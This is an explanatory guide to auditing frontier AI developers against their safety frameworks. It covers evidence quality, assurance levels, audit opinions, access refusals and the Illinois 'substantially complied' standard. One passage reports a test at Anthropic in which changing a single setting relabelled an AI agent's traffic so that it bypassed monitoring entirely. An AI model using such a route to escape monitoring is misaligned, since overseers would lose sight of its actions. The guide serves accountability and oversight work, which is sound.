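Once auditors have collected their evidence, they have to decide how strong a conclusion it supports. That depends on both the amount and the quality of the evidence, and plenty of one doesn't make up for a lack of the other. The example developer's auditor could read the minutes for all 200 model changes and still not know whether the meetings took place. Tracing one change through the chat, call and computing records would give excellent evidence about that change, but almost none about the other 199.

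*Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* sorts evidence into four kinds. Structural evidence, such as organisation charts and board minutes, shows how a company intends to manage safety. Procedural evidence, such as approval emails, helps confirm that its controls exist. Operational evidence, such as staff interviews, shows how people work in practice, and technical evidence, such as system logs, lets a reviewer test claims against the systems themselves. Structural evidence alone gives little assurance because it is too general to expose gaps. An auditor can note the best kind of evidence behind each claim.

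### Limited and reasonable assurance

Accountants offer two levels of assurance, according to *limited assurance vs reasonable assurance*, a guide from the English accounting institute ICAEW. For reasonable assurance, they collect evidence until the risk of a wrong conclusion is acceptably low, then state the conclusion positively, as in "the committee reviewed the changes". For limited assurance, they collect less evidence and state the conclusion negatively, as in "we found nothing to suggest that the committee failed to review the changes". Nobody can give absolute assurance, because the risk never falls to zero.

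An auditor who examined only five changes could truthfully write the negative sentence, but many readers will take it to mean the same thing as the other one. If 5% of the 200 changes were deviations, a random sample of five would contain no deviations 77% of the time. A negative conclusion is therefore useful only if the auditor also reports how much work they did.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

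Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of frontier developers. Their cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Time and access | Estimated cost | What the audit can detect | What the auditor has to assume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of one system, a few internal documents | $300,000 to $600,000 | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | The company's statements are largely true |
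| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least; partial access to model internals, samples of logs, decision records, staff from several departments | About $1 million or more | Negligence, cherry-picked test results, gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | The sampled areas are representative, and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to every model, authority to examine any system or decision | Several million dollars a year | Most concealment, large undisclosed training runs | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
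| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, inspections at short notice, tests of the hardware | Several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Nobody is using an evasion technique unknown to the designers of the checks |

They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies.

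AAL-2 assumes that the sampled items are representative and that the company is honest, and both assumptions matter a great deal when looking for partial imitation. Random selection largely removes the need for the first, but only for items on the list. The second is harder to remove. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that a developer is forging records well enough to pass any AAL-2 audit, and that 80% of other developers would pass. A clean report raises the chance of forgery to 12%, because forgers always pass and some other developers fail.

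An AAL-2 report is therefore good evidence against neglect but not against skilled fraud. Surprise requests and confirmation from outsiders make fraud harder, but the auditor should still state in the conclusion that the findings depend on the audited organization being honest.

### The forecasts and what happened

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-1 audits were already achievable and AAL-2 audits would become achievable by early to mid-2026, given investment in standard methods and in protecting companies' secrets. They thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if significant investment began soon.

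According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), the year's early assessments fell well short of AAL-2. In March, one METR employee spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's internal monitoring. In July and August, METR and the research group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face break-in, but they couldn't query the model involved.

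A longer assessment came closer to an AAL-2 audit. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that a METR team spent 11 weeks between August and October examining Anthropic's test results, computing use and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. AAL-2 calls for an assessment of that length, with that range of evidence. But METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models, and it was studying how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, not whether the company follows its framework. The forecast for AAL-2 was roughly right about what is feasible, although none of these assessments was an AAL-2 audit of a whole company.

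AAL-3 now looks unlikely by early 2027. The employee-like access that Anthropic began giving METR in October is a step towards it, but AAL-3 also requires several accredited auditors, paid by someone other than the developer, and an oversight body that reads the unredacted reports. Neither the accreditation nor the oversight body exists yet for frontier AI. AAL-4 relies on hardware checks that are still immature for the largest models.

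### Four possible opinions

Financial auditors choose among four opinions, and an AI auditor can use the same four. *Auditors' Reports*, a set of university lecture slides, sorts them by whether a problem is material and whether it is pervasive. A pervasive problem affects so much of the subject that a reader can't rely on the rest.

| Opinion | When the auditor gives it | Example |
|---|---|---|
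| Clean | The evidence is sufficient and shows no material deviation | "The committee reviewed model changes as the framework requires." |
| Qualified | There is a material deviation or gap in the evidence, but it is confined to one area | "Except for changes made on public holidays, the committee reviewed model changes as the framework requires." |
| Adverse | The evidence shows failures that are material and pervasive | "The committee did not review model changes as the framework requires." |
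| None (a disclaimer) | The auditor could not get enough evidence, and the gap could hide a material and pervasive problem | "We could not determine whether the committee reviewed model changes." |

In the PCAOB rules quoted by CAQ (2020), an American auditing organisation, the definition of a qualified opinion also begins with "except for". The exception should be specific enough for a reader to know what the opinion still covers.

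IRBA's *ISA 705 Revised*, the South African regulator's edition of an international standard, includes another reason to give no opinion: in extremely rare cases, an auditor may have enough evidence about each of several uncertainties but be unable to judge their combined effect. This could be less rare in AI audits. An auditor might have good evidence about how often a model misbehaves, how often the monitoring misses it and how well the company protects the model's weights, but have no sound way to combine this evidence into a conclusion about the whole system.

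In Illinois, a disclaimer might not count as the required audit, because the Act requires the audit report to describe whether the developer substantially complied, and a disclaimer reaches no conclusion. A developer may be tempted to describe a disclaimer as an audit that found no violations, but doing so could therefore hurt the developer.

### When the developer refuses access

Some gaps in the evidence come from the developer and others from circumstances, such as an audit that began too late for the auditor to observe a process. Under the PCAOB's *AS 3105*, either kind can lead the auditor to qualify the opinion or decline to give one, and the auditor has to explain why. Both kinds limit what the auditor can conclude, but a gap is also evidence against the developer if a compliant developer would have been less likely than a noncompliant one to leave it.

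Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors draw an adverse inference when a company refuses access without adequate justification, with a fair process for settling disputes. Charnock and colleagues propose that developers give a specific reason for each refusal. An auditor can combine the two proposals. The auditor should only narrow the conclusion if the developer gives a specific, plausible reason and offers a substitute, such as letting a vetted specialist read a weapons-related test on site. A refusal should count against the developer if it has the evidence, gives no specific reason and rejects every substitute.

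Suppose 20 of the example developer's 200 changes were for a defence customer, and the developer won't show the files. If the law forbids disclosure, the auditor can sample from the other 180 changes and state that the conclusion doesn't cover the 20. If the developer cites only "commercial sensitivity" but has shown equally sensitive files for other customers, the auditor should keep the 20 in the population and count any that are sampled as deviations. A random sample of 86 would include about nine of them, so the developer could not get a clean result by refusing.

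In Illinois, such a refusal may break the law. Section 10 of the Illinois General Assembly's Act gives the auditor a right to materials, and the audit covers that same section. An auditor could therefore report an unjustified refusal as both a deviation and a scope limitation.

Redactions cause a different problem, because the auditor has seen the evidence but the reader can't. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the reviewers found most informative. The reviewers could still reach a conclusion, but outsiders have to take much of it on trust, so METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can take less on trust with METR's earlier pilot, which involved Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March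 2026)* (2026) stated that, apart from the redactions it noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to the conclusions.

Apollo Research's terms at OpenAI offer another model for disclosure. According to Mowshowitz, if OpenAI declines to confirm something Apollo learned from staff, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits Apollo's conclusions.

### Many minor deviations and one grave one

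Simply counting deviations can make a dangerous failure look less serious than a minor one. Take two hypothetical developers that each made 200 model changes. One developer's committee approved 12 small changes a few hours late, which is a deviation rate of 6%. The other's approved 199 changes on time but never saw the release of the company's most capable model, which is a rate of only 0.5%.

An auditor should judge frequency and severity separately, and either should be enough to reject the claim. Combining them in a points system doesn't solve the problem. If the auditor deducts ten points for the missed release and one for each late approval, the developer with the late approvals still scores worse. A larger deduction for the missed release would fix this example, but a developer could still offset a dangerous release with good paperwork.

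An auditor can judge the severity of a deviation by what it could have allowed to happen. The Illinois Act defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of contributing, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. A deviation that removed a safeguard against an incident on that scale is material even if nothing went wrong.

One finding can also cover a great deal of activity. Charnock and colleagues describe METR's March test at Anthropic, in which the tester found that changing one setting relabelled an AI agent's traffic so that it bypassed monitoring entirely. A list of findings would show this as one defect, although it could have affected any amount of traffic.

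Minor deviations are more serious when they share a cause. If 12 changes were approved late because one manager released them all without waiting for the committee, the committee doesn't control that manager, who may be in charge of the next major release. If the 12 late approvals have unrelated causes, they are more likely to be ordinary carelessness.

*Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* describes grading each commitment as pass or fail, by degree of compliance, or by how confident the reviewer is that the company complied. Grades of confidence are uncommon but worth reporting alongside the degree of compliance, because "partially compliant" could otherwise mean that the auditor is certain 12 approvals were late or only suspects it.

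### What "substantially complied" could mean

The Illinois Act doesn't define "substantially complied", and the phrase has at least three plausible readings. The two developers above would get different verdicts under them.

| Reading | Twelve small changes approved late | One flagship release never reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| At least 95% of items comply | Fails, at 94% | Passes, at 99.5% |
| There is no material deviation | Passes, unless the delays share a serious cause | Fails |
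| The developer achieved the law's purpose despite technical faults | Probably passes | Fails |

The first reading is the easiest to apply and fits the everyday use of "substantially" to mean "mostly". The Act's structure also gives it some support, because the auditor has to describe whether the developer substantially complied and, "if applicable", any material deviations. If one material deviation always ruled out substantial compliance, the legislature might not have needed to ask for both. But an auditor who finds that a developer did not comply also has to explain why, so the list of deviations is useful under every reading.

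American courts' use of the term "substantial compliance" supports the reading based on the law's purpose. They often apply it to conduct that meets a law's essential requirements despite technical faults, and reviewing the most capable model before release is about as essential as any requirement in a safety framework.

Until a court or regulator settles the question, an auditor should say that a developer substantially complied only if its deviation rate is tolerable and it has no material deviations. The report should state this definition. The Act asks for a "description", so the auditor can also give more detail than a yes or no, such as "The committee reviewed 199 of 200 changes on time but never reviewed the release of the most capable model. We therefore conclude that the developer did not substantially comply."

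### What each mistake costs

An auditor can wrongly accept a false claim or wrongly reject a true one. How much evidence is enough depends on what these mistakes cost. If p is the probability that the claim is false, A is the cost of accepting a false claim and R is the cost of rejecting a true one, then accepting costs p × A on average and rejecting costs (1 − p) × R. The auditor should reject the claim, or collect more evidence, when

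p > R ÷ (A + R)

Suppose that wrongly rejecting the example developer's claim would cost it $5 million in delayed sales. For routine models, wrongly accepting the claim might raise the chance of a $1 billion accident by two percentage points, an expected cost of $20 million. The auditor can then accept the claim if it has less than a 20% chance of being false. For more capable models, wrongly accepting the claim might raise the chance of the accident by six points, an expected cost of $60 million, which lowers the 20% limit to 7.7%.

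If ten deviations and none are equally likely at the start, and the audit detects 60% of the deviations it samples, a clean sample of 51 changes lowers the probability of ten deviations to 16%. That is enough for the routine models but not for the more capable ones. The earlier clean sample of 86 lowers the probability to about 5%, which is enough for both.

Developers can reasonably object that demanding more evidence burdens honest companies. *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* notes that detailed sets of controls can be expensive, and that delaying launches until a company complies in every area could reduce staff support for reviews. But the extra fees for a larger sample are modest. At half a day per change and $2,000 a day, examining 35 more changes costs $35,000. Even if the auditor thought the chance of ten deviations was only 2%, the larger sample would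 avoid about $170,000 in expected harm from the more capable models.

False rejections are a more serious burden. Suppose a careful developer has two deviations among its 200 changes, and the auditor rejects the claim after finding one. Raising the sample from 51 to 86 increases the developer's chance of failing from 28% to 45%. A sequential plan avoids much of this unfairness. The objection therefore supports better sampling plans, and smaller audits where little is at stake, but it gives little reason to accept weak evidence about the most capable models.

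A good record should also reduce the amount of new evidence needed. If earlier audits had lowered the starting probability of ten deviations from 50% to 20%, the clean sample of 51 would bring it down to about 4.5%, which is low enough even for the more capable models. Only an independently checked record should count.

The developer bears most of the harm from a false rejection, while a false acceptance mostly harms the public. An auditor who depends on the developer for work will give more weight to harm to the developer, so ideally a regulator should set the values of A and R, which must be fixed before the audit begins. The regulator can also make false rejections less harmful by limiting their consequences. If a failed claim delays only the launches it concerns, auditors can be stricter than if it stops every launch.

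### Two conclusions from one clean sample

Suppose the example developer's auditor examines 86 of the 200 changes in 2028, chosen at random, and finds no deviations. The developer would probably like to publish this conclusion:

> An independent audit found that the company complies with its safety framework and that its models are safe.

The auditor tested one requirement of the framework, not whether any model was safe. Even for that requirement, the sentence is too strong, because if two of the 200 changes had skipped review, the audit would have had a 55% chance of missing both.

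An accurate conclusion from the same sample is longer:

> In 2028 the developer made 200 model changes that its framework required the safety committee to review before wider use. We examined 86 of them, chosen at random, and found no deviations. If ten or more of the 200 had been deviations, we would have had about a 95% chance of finding at least one. This assumes that we recognise 60% of the deviations we examine, as we did in a test with planted defects. If we recognise only 40%, the chance falls to 85%. We also assume that the records are genuine. We traced ten changes through independent systems and found no sign of forgery. We did not assess whether the committee's decisions were sound, or examine internal models whose use was below the agreed limits. This conclusion is not evidence of current practice after 31 December 2029, or after any earlier change to the committee's procedure.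 We will withdraw it if the list of changes or the records prove false.

This follows Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), which proposes building assessments around verifying or falsifying specific safety claims. The figure for 40% sensitivity shows readers how much the result depends on an uncertain assumption. METR's estimate of progress at Anthropic illustrates why this is useful. The central estimate was that models were improving about twice as fast as before, but Lorica reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the tests.

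In Illinois the developer must also publish a summary, which could easily leave out the assumptions. Brundage and colleagues suggest having the auditor attest that the summary is fair. The auditor could also supply a short version, such as "We found no deviations in a random 86 of 200 model changes. If the records are genuine, a deviation rate of 5% or more is unlikely."

The finding about 2028 stays true, but over time it becomes weaker evidence of what the developer is doing now. How quickly this happens depends on the subject. Brundage and colleagues suggest checking slow-moving things such as governance once or twice a year, reviewing releases and incidents when they happen, and monitoring the behaviour of live systems continuously. In a single report, a finding about the committee's procedure might therefore stay current for a year, and one about a filter only until the filter changes.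 Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment with public reports at least every quarter. With only the yearly audit that Illinois requires, a finding about a live system could be out of date for most of the year.
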